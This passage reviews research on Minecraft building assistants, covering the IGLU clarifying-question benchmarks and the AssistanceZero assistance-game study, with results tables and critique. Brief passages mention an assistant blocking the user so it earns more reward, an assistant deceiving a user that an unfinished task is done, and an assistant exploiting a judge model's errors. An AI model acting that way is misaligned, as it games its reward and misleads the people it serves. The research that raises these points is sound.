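Researchers score these builders with F1, which combines precision (the share of the system's actions that match the human's) and recall (the share of the human's actions that the system reproduces):

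F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If the human laid the red row leading away from the tower and the system laid it alongside the tower, the two rows share at most one block, so precision, recall and F1 are each at most 1/3.

Shi and colleagues' builder reached an F1 of 39.4%, compared with 18.7% for the earlier system, which they retrained under the same conditions. In 2025, Jayannavar and colleagues reached 53.0% with Llama-CRAFTS, a language model trained on the corpus and on artificial conversations. This was 6 points above the previous best system on their revised test. Scores on that test aren't directly comparable with the 2022 scores. They identify spatial reasoning as the main obstacle. Models trained only on the human conversations did badly even on the simpler artificial ones.

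A low score can also come from an ambiguous instruction. *Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation for Situated Action Generation* (2024) gives the example "One block away from the edge, place a green block", where the recorded answer is a single cell. An 11 by 11 floor has 32 cells that are one block in from the edge. Unless the earlier conversation rules some of them out, a builder that understands the instruction and picks one of them at random has a 1 in 32 chance of matching the human's choice.

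The IGLU competitions opened the problem to outside teams. *Interactive Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment* (Kiseleva, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports on the 2021 edition, which had one track for automated architects and another for "silent" builders. The organisers postponed a track for builders that ask questions because it was too difficult. The winning builder acted mostly at random but usually chose colours suggested by the conversation. It scored 0.365 for completion, compared with 0.34 for a trained neural network, and three human judges also preferred it.

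Kiseleva, Skrynnik and colleagues acknowledge in *IGLU 2022* (2022) that the 2021 scoring favoured random behaviour because it used the best moment of each attempt instead of the final structure. They corrected this for the second competition and tested a new baseline builder that received the exact target instead of an instruction. It placed or removed single blocks correctly in almost 90% of attempts but completed the whole structure in only 25%. Asking questions would not have helped this builder, because it already had all the information an architect could give.

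### Predicting when a person would ask

The 2022 competition divided the work into building, deciding when to ask and deciding what to ask. To collect examples, the organisers had one person add to a half-finished structure for a minute and then write instructions for repeating the changes. A second person either followed the instructions or marked them as unclear and asked a question. In the final dataset, which *IDAT* (2024) describes, people marked 1,056 of the 8,136 instructions (about 13%) as unclear.

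Kiseleva, Skrynnik and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment*, give the results of the second competition:

| Task | Measure | Baseline | Best prize winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to ask | F1 | 0.732 | 0.766 |
| What to ask | Mean reciprocal rank | 0.341 | 0.596 |
| Building | F1 | 0.150 | 0.254 |

In the second task, the systems ranked a pool of existing questions rather than writing their own, as Shi, Ramos and colleagues (2023) explain in *When and What to Ask Through World States and Text Instructions*. A system earned 1 point if it ranked the human's question first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on, with no points below twentieth place. The winners were much better than the baseline at ranking questions but only slightly better at deciding when to ask. The organisers hoped that teams would later combine the parts into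 one builder, but they scored each task separately, so the competition doesn't show whether asking led to better structures.

Shi and colleagues had already trained a single model to choose between building, asking for clarification and sending another kind of message. They tested it at 2,145 points in the human conversations. The human builder had built at 1,616 of those points, asked for clarification at 163 and sent another kind of message at 366. The model made the same choice as the human 80% of the time, but a model that always chose to build would have scored 75%.

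It recognised 64% of the points where the human had asked for clarification. Based on the published percentages, it chose to ask at about 309 points in total, and the human had asked for clarification at only about 104 of them. Some of the remaining decisions to ask may still have been sensible, because the "other" category includes requests to check finished work.

Training one model both to build and to ask made it worse at each. The share of its choices that matched the human's fell to 72%, below that of a model that always builds. Its F1 for building fell to 28.4%, compared with 35.0% for a model trained on the same building examples but only to build. The model never wrote out its questions or received answers, so the experiment measures only the harm from training a model to ask, not any benefit that asking might bring.

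All these tests treat the human's choice as the correct one. *IDAT* notes that different people ask different questions about the same instruction, so a system can lose points for a useful question that someone else might have asked. People also don't ask when a question would have saved them work. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) examined 100 conversations from the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus. At 16 points, the architect's words could refer to more than one object or place, as in "the red end" of a row with two red ends. The human builders didn't ask about any of these at the time.

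Builders who guessed instead of asking sometimes had to fix their work later. One misunderstood "the previous one" and had to correct the structure. Another heard "now the same thing on the other side", went ahead without asking, and later had to make extensive changes. A classifier that perfectly predicted human behaviour would not have triggered a question in either case. Many other ambiguities were harmless, though. When an architect says "that is great", the builder rarely needs to know what "that" refers to.

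### Whether the answer improves the structure

In *Improving Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment by Interacting with Agents*, Mehta, Teruel and colleagues (2023) tested whether asking questions helps a builder. They let the builder question a simulated architect, then compared what it built after getting an answer with what it would have built otherwise. Their baseline was BART, a small language model, which they trained to turn IGLU instructions into block positions and which could not ask questions.

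They then added four kinds of help. The architect could tell the builder which region to use, how many blocks to place, which direction to move its first attempt, or how many blocks it had got wrong. A program produced this help by filling in sentence templates with details from the correct answer.

To decide whether to ask, the builder first predicts where the blocks should go. Separate models then generate a likely version of each kind of help, and the builder makes a new prediction with each one. If a new prediction has many more blocks than the first, the system concludes that the builder needs that kind of help. It then asks a prepared question on that point, such as "What quadrant should the block be placed in?", and receives an accurate answer.

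The table compares this builder with others that received help every time. The reward measures overlap with the target, and lower distances are better. Instructions required 3.4 blocks on average.

| Builder | Reward | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 1.26 | 12.64 |
| Asks when it seems confused | 1.29 | 13.07 |
| Always told the region | 1.39 | 11.64 |
| Always told the number of blocks | 1.32 | 18.93 |
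| Always told which way to move its attempt | 1.66 | 11.66 |
| Guesses for itself which way to move its attempt | 1.74 | 5.10 |

Asking raised the average reward by only 0.03, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 across the 1,238 test cases, and the distance got slightly worse. This gain is too small to show that the questions helped, though Mehta and colleagues describe it as an improvement. They suggest that the builder couldn't always tell when it needed help. That would fit the larger gains from always telling it the region or direction.

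But the best builder received nothing from the architect. It guessed the direction itself and was right 30% of the time, compared with 25% for choosing among the four directions at random. Mehta and colleagues think wrong guesses did little harm because the first attempt was usually wrong in those cases too. Since this builder improved without learning anything new about the user's goal, some of the benefit of accurate help may also have come from having a second attempt rather than from the information. The builder also struggled to use some correct answers, placing blocks farther from the target on average when it knew how many to place.

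### Language models as builders

Madge and colleagues also gave several language models the conversations up to the point where a question might have been useful. The prompt told the models to include a question if an instruction might be unclear. Llama 3.3, the largest model tested, asked a relevant question about 5 of the 16 ambiguous references, and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 asked about 3 of them. The older Llama 2 asked about none of them with the standard prompt, but asked about 3 of them when given an example of step-by-step reasoning.

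Some of these questions addressed the point the human builder had missed. Given the instruction "the same thing on the other side", a model asked whether it should mirror the blocks, a question that might have prevented the later changes. But the architect's next message was already in the record, so no one could answer. Madge and colleagues say they didn't measure whether the questions would have been useful. The models also asked more questions as they improved, from 276 with Llama 2 to 383 with Llama 3.3, and a real architect would have had to deal with all of them.

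*MineCEraft* (2026), a newer benchmark, evaluates language models as construction engineers in Minecraft. Its prompt forbids questions, even about dimensions or location, and requires the models to start building immediately, so the benchmark doesn't test whether today's more capable models ask well.

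## Minecraft house building: how the assistance game was solved

In the house-building game of Laidlaw and colleagues, the user sees a plan of the house, and the assistant must infer it from the blocks the user places and removes. Laidlaw and colleagues needed a training method that could handle a huge number of possible plans, and a model of the human user to train the assistant with. To choose them, they compared assistants trained in different ways and measured how well a simulated user built alone. These tests have no command-following baseline because the user gives no commands. The comparisons with autocomplete, imitation and real users came later.

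### The Minecraft Building Assistance Game

The players build in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells. Each cell contains one of ten block types, including air. At each step, a player can do nothing, move one cell in any of six directions, break a block or place one. To place a block, the player chooses a cell and a block type, which gives 1,100 × 10 = 11,000 combinations. Laidlaw and colleagues count over 20,000 actions. That total seems to include handing blocks to the other player, which matters only in a version of the game where players have to collect materials. In the experiments, both players had unlimited blocks, so the assistant couldn't help just by fetching supplies. Most actions are impossible at any given moment, since players have a limited reach and can't break air.

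The plans come from CraftAssist, a collection of houses that people built when asked to make any house they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues shrank some of the larger ones to fit a space of 9 × 8 × 8 cells. They estimated that there were about 10^400 possible goals, compared with 661 in the household experiments with NOPA. An assistant can still make good guesses, because houses have a regular structure and the start of a wall or roof is a good clue to the rest. Laidlaw and colleagues tested every assistant on houses that it hadn't seen in training.

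Minecraft runs too slowly for this much training, so the researchers wrote a simulator that is about 100 times as fast. The released code, *Minecraft Building Assistance Game*, can run by itself or connect to a real Minecraft game, where people can play with the assistant.

### What the reward encourages

The shared reward is the amount by which the players' actions reduce the edit distance to the plan:

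R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ).

Here θ is the plan, s is the state before the players act and s′ is the state afterwards. The edit distance d is the smallest number of placements and removals that would turn the current structure into the planned one. (The formula printed in the paper has the two terms the other way round, which would penalise progress. Its text makes the intention clear: a correct action earns +1 and an incorrect one −1.)

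Suppose the assistant believes with probability p that a block belongs in an empty cell. If it places the block, its immediate expected reward is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1.

At p = 0.7 the expected reward is 0.4, and at p = 0.4 it is −0.2. Doing nothing gives a reward of 0, so placing the block has a higher immediate expected reward only if the assistant is more than 50% sure.

This calculation assumes that a wrong block always loses a point, but according to the paper's appendix, a block of the wrong type earns 0 if another block belongs in that cell. The expected reward is then p − r, where r is the probability that the cell should stay empty. If the assistant assigns a 100% chance to a wall belonging there but only a 30% chance to stone being the right material, placing stone still has an expected reward of 0.3. If stone is wrong, the user may have to break the block and place another,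 which takes two actions instead of one.

The reward doesn't count that extra work. Without discounting, the rewards for a whole game add up to the distance at the start minus the distance at the end, however many blocks the players misplace and remove. The discount factor of 0.95 adds an incentive to finish quickly, since a point earned 14 steps later is worth about half as much. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore measured the user's effort separately, by counting the blocks the user placed and broke.

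### Why PPO learned to build almost nothing

The researchers first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method. PPO lets a neural network act, then makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected and less likely if they led to less. It doesn't plan ahead. PPO easily taught the network to build whole houses when it could see the house plan, but when the plan was hidden, the trained assistant gave the simulated user no help.

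Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this mainly to noise in the reward. Because the players share a reward, the assistant may earn a point for something the user did. It may also lose a point for a sensible guess that was wrong. PPO has to learn from this signal both what the plan probably is and how to act on it.

At the start of training, the network has learned nothing about houses. As an invented example, suppose its typical placement has a 5% chance of being right and an 80% chance of filling a cell that should stay empty. The expected reward is 0.05 − 0.80 = −0.75, whereas standing still earns 0. The clearest early lesson is therefore to stop building, and an assistant that stops gets less practice in telling good placements from bad ones.

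Laidlaw and colleagues improved the PPO assistant slightly by removing the network's memory, and again by rewarding the assistant only for its own actions. They warn that the second change could be dangerous, because the assistant may earn more reward by preventing the user from acting so that it can do the work itself. They also added a training signal for choosing the right block type. The best PPO assistant used all three changes and built 7.2% of the house.

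When Laidlaw and colleagues trained the network in the best version to predict the plan as well, the assistant's share of the house fell from 7.2% to 2.8%. Evidently, the assistant also needed a way to use its predictions when choosing actions.

### How AssistanceZero plans for a hidden goal

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero chooses moves with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible continuations and spends more time on the promising ones. The rules of chess determine the position after each move and who wins, but in the building game the next state also depends on what the user does, and the reward depends on a plan the assistant can't see.

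AssistanceZero therefore uses a neural network with four outputs, all calculated from the history of the game so far:

- the policy, which gives a probability for each action the assistant could take;
- the value, an estimate of the future reward;
- the goal, which gives the probability of each block type in each cell of the finished house;
- the next human action, which gives a probability for each action the user could take.

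The goal output consists of 1,100 × 10 = 11,000 probabilities, so the program doesn't have to list 10^400 plans. These probabilities are enough to estimate the reward because each placement or removal changes only one cell. Separate probabilities for each cell can't express the belief that a wall is either all stone or all wood. But once the user places a stone block, the network can raise the probability of stone along the whole wall.

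Each simulation in the search has four steps:

1. Starting from the current situation, the program picks the assistant action a with the highest score Q(a) + π(a) × √N / (1 + n(a)). Q(a) is the average result of a in earlier simulations, π(a) is its probability under the policy, N is the total number of tries so far and n(a) is the number of tries for a. The second term favours actions that the network considers promising but the search has rarely tried.
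2. It draws a user action from the network's predictions, works out the new state, and estimates the reward from the goal probabilities.
3. It repeats these two steps until it reaches a situation that it hasn't simulated before. There it asks the network for new outputs, including a value for everything that might follow.
4. It uses the rewards and the value to update Q for each action along the way.

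If the search has made 16 tries so far and the policy gives two actions a probability of 0.3 each, the one tried five times gets a bonus of 0.3 × 4 / 6 = 0.2, and the one never tried gets 1.2. The program ran 100 simulations per decision in training, too few to try thousands of placements. It therefore chooses the kind of action first, such as placing a block, and then the cell and block type.

When the program estimates the reward for the user's simulated action, it uses the goal probabilities from after that action, because the action is evidence about the user's plan. For the assistant's action, it can use the probabilities from before the action, since the assistant doesn't know the plan and so its action is not evidence about the plan. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the same distinction with the do-operator, but here the purpose is to make the reward estimates less noisy.

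Because the goal probabilities change during a simulation, the search can also recognise when it would be better to wait and watch the user.

### Training the four outputs

During training the simulator knows the plan, so it can tell the network how good its predictions were. The network learns by reducing a loss, which is an average over the steps of the game of

D(search ‖ policy) + 0.01 × (V − G)² − 3 log P(θ) + λ D(P ‖ P_old) − log P(a_H).

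D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The terms have the following effects:

- D(search ‖ policy) trains the policy to choose the actions that the search preferred.
- (V − G)² trains the value V to match G, the discounted reward that the players went on to earn.
- −log P(θ) is large when the network gives the real plan a low probability.
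- D(P ‖ P_old) keeps the goal prediction P close to P_old, the prediction the network made when it originally played that step. Without this term, the network adapts too closely to the houses it has seen most recently. The weight λ rises from 0 to 30 during training.
- −log P(a_H) is large when the network gives the user's real next action a low probability.

The program alternates between playing and learning. A better policy gives the search a better starting point, and the policy then trains on the better choices the search finds. Goal prediction has its own training signal, so the program no longer has to learn it from a noisy reward.

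### Results with a simulated user

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants on 1,000 new houses with a simulated user, which was a human model trained by behaviour cloning. The changes to PPO in the table are cumulative.

| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (human model alone) | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
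| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| PPO, rewarded only for its own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| PPO, with extra training on block types | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero without search during the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

AssistanceZero saved the simulated user 42 actions, or 21%, and the pair completed 9 percentage points more of the house. The assistant contributed more than these savings show, because it also placed blocks in parts of the house that the user alone would have left unfinished.

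Turning off the search during the test made no difference, so AssistanceZero's advantage doesn't come from extra computation before each action. By the end of training, the policy had apparently learned what it could from the search. However, the published settings imply that AssistanceZero trained for about 8.2 million game steps, compared with 4.9 million for the PPO assistant, and it also ran 100 simulations at each step. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gap would remain with equal computation, although the PPO assistant's tendency to stop building suggests that more training alone wouldn't have closed it.

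The assistant needed memory to be useful. In a separate set of runs, the full system built 25.2% of the house and the user took 154 actions. Without memory, the assistant's contribution was −0.6%, so it did slightly more harm than good, and the user took 192 actions. PPO, by contrast, did slightly better without memory. The loss of the whole benefit is surprising because a network without memory can still see every block and who last changed each cell. Removing the term that keeps goal predictions stable had a smaller effect, reducing the assistant's share to 18.1%.

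Unlike Fern and colleagues in their door game, Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test an assistant that knew the goal, so we don't know how much room for improvement remains.

AssistanceZero also has no guarantee of finding a best response. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* offers guarantees for its much smaller repeated game, in which both the human and the assistant learn. It measures assistance regret, the difference between the reward the two players get and the reward the best pair of policies would have gotten in hindsight. Over many rounds, its algorithms approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of that best result. Halving the remaining gap takes roughly 16 times as many rounds, or 4 times as many if the players share a string of random numbers. The running time is polynomial in the number of states and actions, which is fast for a small game but impractical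 when there are 10^400 possible plans.

### Choosing among eight human models

To find a simulated user that would prepare an assistant for real people, Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models of three kinds.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained two of the models, one with PPO and the other with AlphaZero, to maximise the reward while building houses alone with the plan in view. The PPO version approximates the common assumption that people are roughly rational.

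Three others use behaviour cloning, trained on 18 recorded games in which five people built houses. In half the games they built alone, and in the other half they had help from an experienced Minecraft player who couldn't see the plan. One model learned from the solo games, another from the assisted games and the third from all 18.

The last three use piKL, which Jacob, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021). It runs a tree search for actions that earn reward, but uses a cloned policy to keep the search close to what people do. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) suggests that piKL may model strong players better than cloning alone, because it can play much better while predicting human moves about as accurately. Laidlaw and colleagues built one piKL model on each of their cloned models.

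The table compares the models with real people. Prediction error is the cross entropy, which is the average of −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to each action people took. The last three columns show how much of a house each model built alone.

| Human model | Error, solo games | Error, assisted games | After 5 min | After 10 min | After 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
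| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Cloned, solo games | 2.11 | 2.15 | 13% | 30% | 58% |
| Cloned, assisted games | 2.13 | 2.06 | 18% | 40% | 71% |
| Cloned, all games | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, solo games | 2.18 | 2.37 | 40% | 66% | 82% |
| piKL, assisted games | 2.25 | 2.29 | 42% | 74% | 92% |
| piKL, all games | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| People | – | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

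With natural logarithms, an error of 1.89 means the model typically gave the person's action a probability of about 15%, compared with about 1 in 200,000 for the PPO model. Both reward-maximising models also built much faster than people.

The cloned models predicted single actions best but built too slowly. Laidlaw and colleagues think small errors accumulate because a few unusual actions put a cloned model in a situation that its training recordings don't cover, where it makes more errors. The search in piKL corrects this by steering the model back towards the plan, but makes its predictions slightly worse.

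A setting in piKL controls how closely it follows the cloned policy, and Laidlaw and colleagues chose its value partly to match people's speed. With a looser setting, the model built 60% of a house in five minutes, while people built 42%. With a stricter one, it predicted people's actions slightly better but built only 36%.

### Testing assistants with unfamiliar partners

Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an AssistanceZero assistant with each of the eight human models and tested each assistant with all eight, on 100 houses per pair. Their results show how many actions the human model needed. The first column of numbers is the median across all eight test partners.

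| Assistant's training partner | Median, all test partners | Test partner: cloned, all games | Test partner: piKL, all games |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 241 | 200 | 250 |
| PPO | 227 | 191 | 230 |
| AlphaZero | 212 | 192 | 215 |
| Cloned, solo games | 204 | 164 | 208 |
| Cloned, assisted games | 190 | 163 | 204 |
| Cloned, all games | 201 | 166 | 204 |
| piKL, solo games | 181 | 171 | 192 |
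| piKL, assisted games | 176 | 166 | 187 |
| piKL, all games | 182 | 159 | 183 |

The assistants trained with reward-maximising partners saved the fewest actions. A likely reason is that their partners rarely made mistakes, so the assistants never learned to interpret a misplaced block. Those partners also finished almost the whole house within five minutes, which left the assistants little time to practise helping. Carroll and colleagues found a similar weakness in Overcooked agents trained only with near-perfect partners.

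Assistants trained with piKL partners had the lowest median action counts. The median share of the house completed was between 84% and 89% for all the assistants, compared with 87% for the human models alone, so the lower counts didn't come from leaving houses unfinished. The PPO model was the only partner that no assistant helped. It needed 389 actions alone and between 401 and 537 with an assistant, probably because it already built nearly everything itself and the assistants got in its way.

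Laidlaw and colleagues chose the assistant trained with the piKL model based on all 18 games. The version based on the assisted games had a median six actions lower, but that difference means little with 100 houses per pair. The model based on all 18 games also predicted people's actions better.

The cross-tests probably favour the cloned and piKL training partners, since six of the eight test partners came from the same recordings of five people. All three piKL models also plan as if the other player will do nothing, whereas a real user may leave the roof to an assistant that has started on it.

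## Minecraft house building: the assistant against autocomplete and imitation

After choosing a training partner, Laidlaw and colleagues compared the AssistanceZero assistant with two others based on common ways of building AI assistants. One works like code autocomplete, and the other imitates an expert helper. For all three, the data on human builders came from the same 18 recorded games.

### How they made the rivals

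The autocomplete assistant needed far more training data than the 18 recorded games, so Laidlaw and colleagues had a human model, trained to imitate the players in all 18, build houses in 10,000 simulated games. They deleted the house plans from these games and trained a neural network to predict the builder's next action from the remaining data. They compare this to Codex, a programming model trained on code from GitHub. That code also shows how people solved problems but doesn't separately record their goals.

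To make the assistant act only when it is confident of the user's next move, Laidlaw and colleagues choose its actions at a low "temperature" of 0.3, which raises each probability to a power and then rescales the results to sum to one:

new P(a) ∝ P(a)^(1/0.3).

Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.4 to the user standing still and 0.1 to each of six possible block placements, for a 60% chance that the user places a block. After the adjustment, the chance that the assistant places any block falls to about 6%. If the whole 60% were on a single placement, the chance of the assistant making it would rise to 79%.

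This rule can stop the assistant from building even when it has a good idea of what the house will look like. For example, if a house has an outline of 8 by 7 cells, the top row of its walls has 26 blocks. The assistant may be 90% sure that each of those blocks belongs there. But if the user could start anywhere, the chance of any particular block coming next is less than 4%, so an autocomplete assistant waits. AssistanceZero only has to estimate whether a block belongs in the finished house, so it can start on the row immediately.

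The imitator starts from the same network, except for the layers that choose actions. Laidlaw and colleagues trained it to copy the experienced player who had helped in nine of the recorded games, which is the study's version of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). That player couldn't see the plan either, so the network had examples of someone working out what to build. To get more training data from the nine games, the researchers randomly swapped block types in the recordings, so that a stone wall might become a wooden one.

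They also tuned the SFT assistant, testing 540 combinations of settings on 100 houses each with a simulated user. They retested the best 20 on 1,000 houses each and kept the one that built the largest share of the house. The paper reports only one temperature for the autocomplete assistant. A less cautious setting might have helped more, or it might have left the user with more mistakes to fix. This assistant places real blocks, so someone has to break the wrong ones, whereas a programmer can usually ignore a code autocomplete suggestion.

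### Results with a simulated user

The main comparison used the piKL model based on all 18 games as the simulated user. This model builds at about the same speed as people.

| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (human model alone) | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| SFT | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

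AssistanceZero saved the simulated user 66 actions, or 27%. The autocomplete and imitation assistants saved four or five, which is about the margin of error, so it isn't clear that they helped.

The margins of error for AssistanceZero are about three times as wide as those for the other assistants. Margins that wide would suggest a test on about a tenth as many houses, but the paper reports 1,000 houses for every assistant. The reduction in actions is far too large for the wider margins to matter, but the extra 2.6 percentage points of the house completed could be partly due to chance.

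A bigger concern is that AssistanceZero had trained with this same partner. The autocomplete assistant had learned to predict the cloned model, which builds more slowly, and Laidlaw and colleagues had also used the cloned model to choose the SFT assistant's settings. The partner in the main comparison was therefore more familiar to AssistanceZero than to the other assistants.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the same AssistanceZero assistant with different human models. It saved 23% to 27% of actions with the three piKL models, and 10%, 12% and 21% with the three cloned models. The savings were therefore smaller with less familiar partners but didn't disappear, at least among partners based on the same recordings. The paper gives no such results for the two rivals, so we can't tell whether they would also have done better with a cloned partner.

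### The study with 16 people

*Scalably Solving Assistance Games* (Laidlaw et al., 2024), an earlier workshop version of the work, claimed only that AssistanceZero helped simulated humans. For the 2025 paper, the researchers recruited 16 people and paid each with a $20 gift card.

Each participant got a different house, which none of the assistants had seen before. Laidlaw and colleagues showed participants the house as a transparent blueprint laid over the game. Participants built it once alone for practice, then four more times:

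- alone;
- with the SFT assistant;
- with the AssistanceZero assistant;
- with a human expert.

The researchers left out the autocomplete assistant. The expert, who couldn't see the blueprint, was Micah Carroll, first author of the 2019 Overcooked study. AssistanceZero ran 20 simulations per decision, about as many as an ordinary gaming graphics card could run in real time.

People get faster when they build the same house five times, so the order of the conditions matters. Laidlaw and colleagues used a Latin square design, in which each condition comes first, second, third and fourth equally often. The study was single-blind, so participants did not know who or what was helping them, or even whether the three assistants were different. This reduces the risk that they rated the human higher because he was human, though some may have guessed.

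After each round, participants rated the assistant's helpfulness from 1 to 5. Laidlaw and colleagues also asked participants whether they could predict what the assistant would do, whether it understood their intentions, whether they wanted it to be more or less active, and whether they preferred building with it to building alone.

| Assistant | Average helpfulness | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
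| SFT | 1.7 | 1.4–2.0 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | 2.7–3.5 |
| Human expert | 4.0 | 3.5–4.5 |

AssistanceZero closed about 60% of the gap between the imitator and the expert. One caption in the paper calls it "nearly as helpful" as the expert, but the main text's phrase, a "sizeable gap", fits the scores better. Its score of 3.1 is only just above the middle of the scale. Participants commented that the SFT assistant was no help at all.

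Laidlaw and colleagues measured effort by counting the blocks each participant placed and broke, then dividing by that person's count when building alone. This keeps a slow builder or a large house from distorting the average. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05). The average reduction appears only in a chart in the paper.

The test was one-sided, so it could detect only a reduction. With 16 people, an average saving passes a one-sided test if it is at least about 1.75 times its standard error. A two-sided test, which could also detect the assistant making things worse, requires 2.13 times. The paper doesn't give the exact p-value, so we don't know whether the result would pass a two-sided test. The test also compared AssistanceZero only with building alone. The evidence that it beat the imitator with real people comes mainly from the ratings,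 where the two confidence intervals are far apart.

### Learning from a correction

Participants were most impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. In one game, it built the stone walls of a house one block too high. The user broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant then helped break the rest.

When the user breaks a block, it becomes much more likely that the cell should be empty. The houses in training mostly had level walls, so the network can apply the same conclusion to the rest of the row without a programmed rule. Suppose the assistant had been 80% sure that each block in the top row belonged there, and one correction lowers this to 10%. The expected reward for breaking each remaining block then rises from −0.6 to 0.8. In the house with 26 blocks in the top row, an assistant that didn't learn from the correction would leave the user with 25 more blocks to break.

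The SFT assistant probably had few chances to learn this, because it copied an experienced player who is unlikely to have built many walls too high. The nine games may contain no example of recovering from such a mistake. AssistanceZero made many mistakes during its own training and could learn from how its partner responded to them.

Laidlaw and colleagues describe two other kinds of help. After the user had outlined a foundation, the assistant dug out the middle, and after the user had started a roof, the assistant continued building it while the user worked elsewhere. Unlike the digging, the roof required a reasonable guess at the shape of the house, but they don't report how much of the total saving came from each. They also report no baseline that acts as often as AssistanceZero but ignores the user, so we can't tell how much of the 27% saving in simulation came from understanding a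 particular house and how much from knowing what houses usually look like.

### Nine games of expert help

The SFT assistant had nine games of expert help to copy, whereas AssistanceZero trained on the equivalent of nearly 5,500 maximum-length games, all with feedback based on the real plan. The comparison therefore tests two complete training methods and doesn't isolate the effect of inferring goals.

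It is reasonable to count this as a real advantage of the assistance game, because recordings of expert help are scarce in most fields, and Laidlaw and colleagues used theirs to build a partner that AssistanceZero could practise with indefinitely. The PPO assistants trained in the same simulator but barely helped, so practice alone wasn't enough.

But the result doesn't show that imitation is a poor way to learn to help, because AssistanceZero's own policy learns by imitating the choices of its search, and it helped just as much with the search turned off. A network can evidently learn to help by imitation if it sees enough good examples. An SFT assistant trained on 1,000 expert games, or on recordings of AssistanceZero itself, might do much better than one trained on nine expert games. Laidlaw and colleagues don't report how the SFT assistant's performance changes with the number of recordings.

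The method also needs a simulator and an exact reward. In Minecraft house building, each block is either right or wrong, and a program can check millions of them. Where designers have many recorded examples of help but no reliable way to score new attempts, imitation may be more practical.

### No way to give a command

Participants in the study couldn't tell an assistant what to build. They could only place and break blocks, and the assistants had to infer what they were trying to build. The study has no command-following baseline, so it can't show whether goal inference is better than following instructions.

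An assistant that follows commands could be hard to beat on this task, because a person who can see the complete blueprint can describe much of it in a few words. Minecraft has a built-in command that fills a box with one type of block. In the example house, walls three blocks high need 78 placements, or four uses of the fill command, one for each wall. If each command counted as one action, the user would save 74 actions on the walls alone, more than AssistanceZero saved the simulated user on an entire house. Typing coordinates takes longer than placing a block, however, so the number of actions isn't a fair measure of effort.

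Language models would make a command-following condition easier to run. *Talking-to-Build* (2025) studies Minecraft players who tell a language model what they want, and the model turns their requests into game commands. The model doesn't always take requests literally. When one player asked for a "puppy robot", which doesn't exist in the game, the system created a tame wolf with that name. Experimenters who wanted a pure command-following baseline would have to prevent such interpretation, although many users would probably like it.

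The blueprint also gave participants an unusually clear goal. They knew exactly where every block should go, had no reason to change their minds and hadn't chosen the house themselves. Someone designing their own house may start a wall just to see how it looks, and an assistant trained on people with fixed plans could assume they want the wall and finish it.

### Why there was no RLHF assistant

The paper presents assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but it compares AssistanceZero only with SFT, the stage before RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues give three reasons for leaving out RLHF. Single movements are difficult to judge, RLHF usually involves one agent while the house-building game has a second player, and SFT alone can often perform nearly as well as RLHF in language models.

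The second player is the less serious obstacle. AssistanceZero avoids this problem by keeping its human model fixed, and an RLHF assistant could train with the same model. People could also judge a minute of help at a time instead of a single step, since a minute is long enough to see whether a wall is going up in the right place.

The claim that SFT comes close to RLHF is hard to apply to the Minecraft experiment because it concerns language models that already know a great deal before fine-tuning. The SFT assistant in Minecraft built only 2.9% of the house, so feedback might have helped it considerably, though an RLHF assistant might still have lost to AssistanceZero.

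### The proposal for language models

Laidlaw and colleagues end with a sketch of how to train a chat assistant in the same way. Each part of the game has a counterpart:

| Part of the game | House building | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Moves, placements and removals | Messages |
| State | Blocks and players | The conversation so far |
| Hidden goal θ | The plan of the house | A written description of a task |
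| Human model | piKL | A language model playing a person with that task |
| Reward | Edit distance to the plan | A language model judging whether the task is done |

The human model could also learn from real conversations. The assistant's reward covers the whole conversation, so a clarifying question can increase that reward if it improves the final result, even when it makes the first reply less useful. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that rewarding single replies for high ratings discourages such questions.

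They also expect less deception, because the judge scores the assistant against the real task. An assistant that convinces the simulated user that an unfinished job is done should still get a low score. For programming, the hidden goal could be a set of tests, some of which even the user can't see. If the user knows about seven of ten equally weighted tests, an assistant that passes only those seven may fully satisfy the user but earns 0.7 of the possible reward. This gives the assistant an incentive to look for bugs that the user hasn't noticed.

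Moving from houses to conversations would remove some of the conditions that made AssistanceZero work. The reward in Minecraft was exact, but a language-model judge can make mistakes, and an assistant could learn to exploit them. The Minecraft network could also predict a house as separate probabilities for 1,100 cells. A person's task doesn't divide naturally into parts like this, and a search would have to choose among an enormous number of possible messages. Laidlaw and colleagues call their outline a vision and don't test it.

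### Later work

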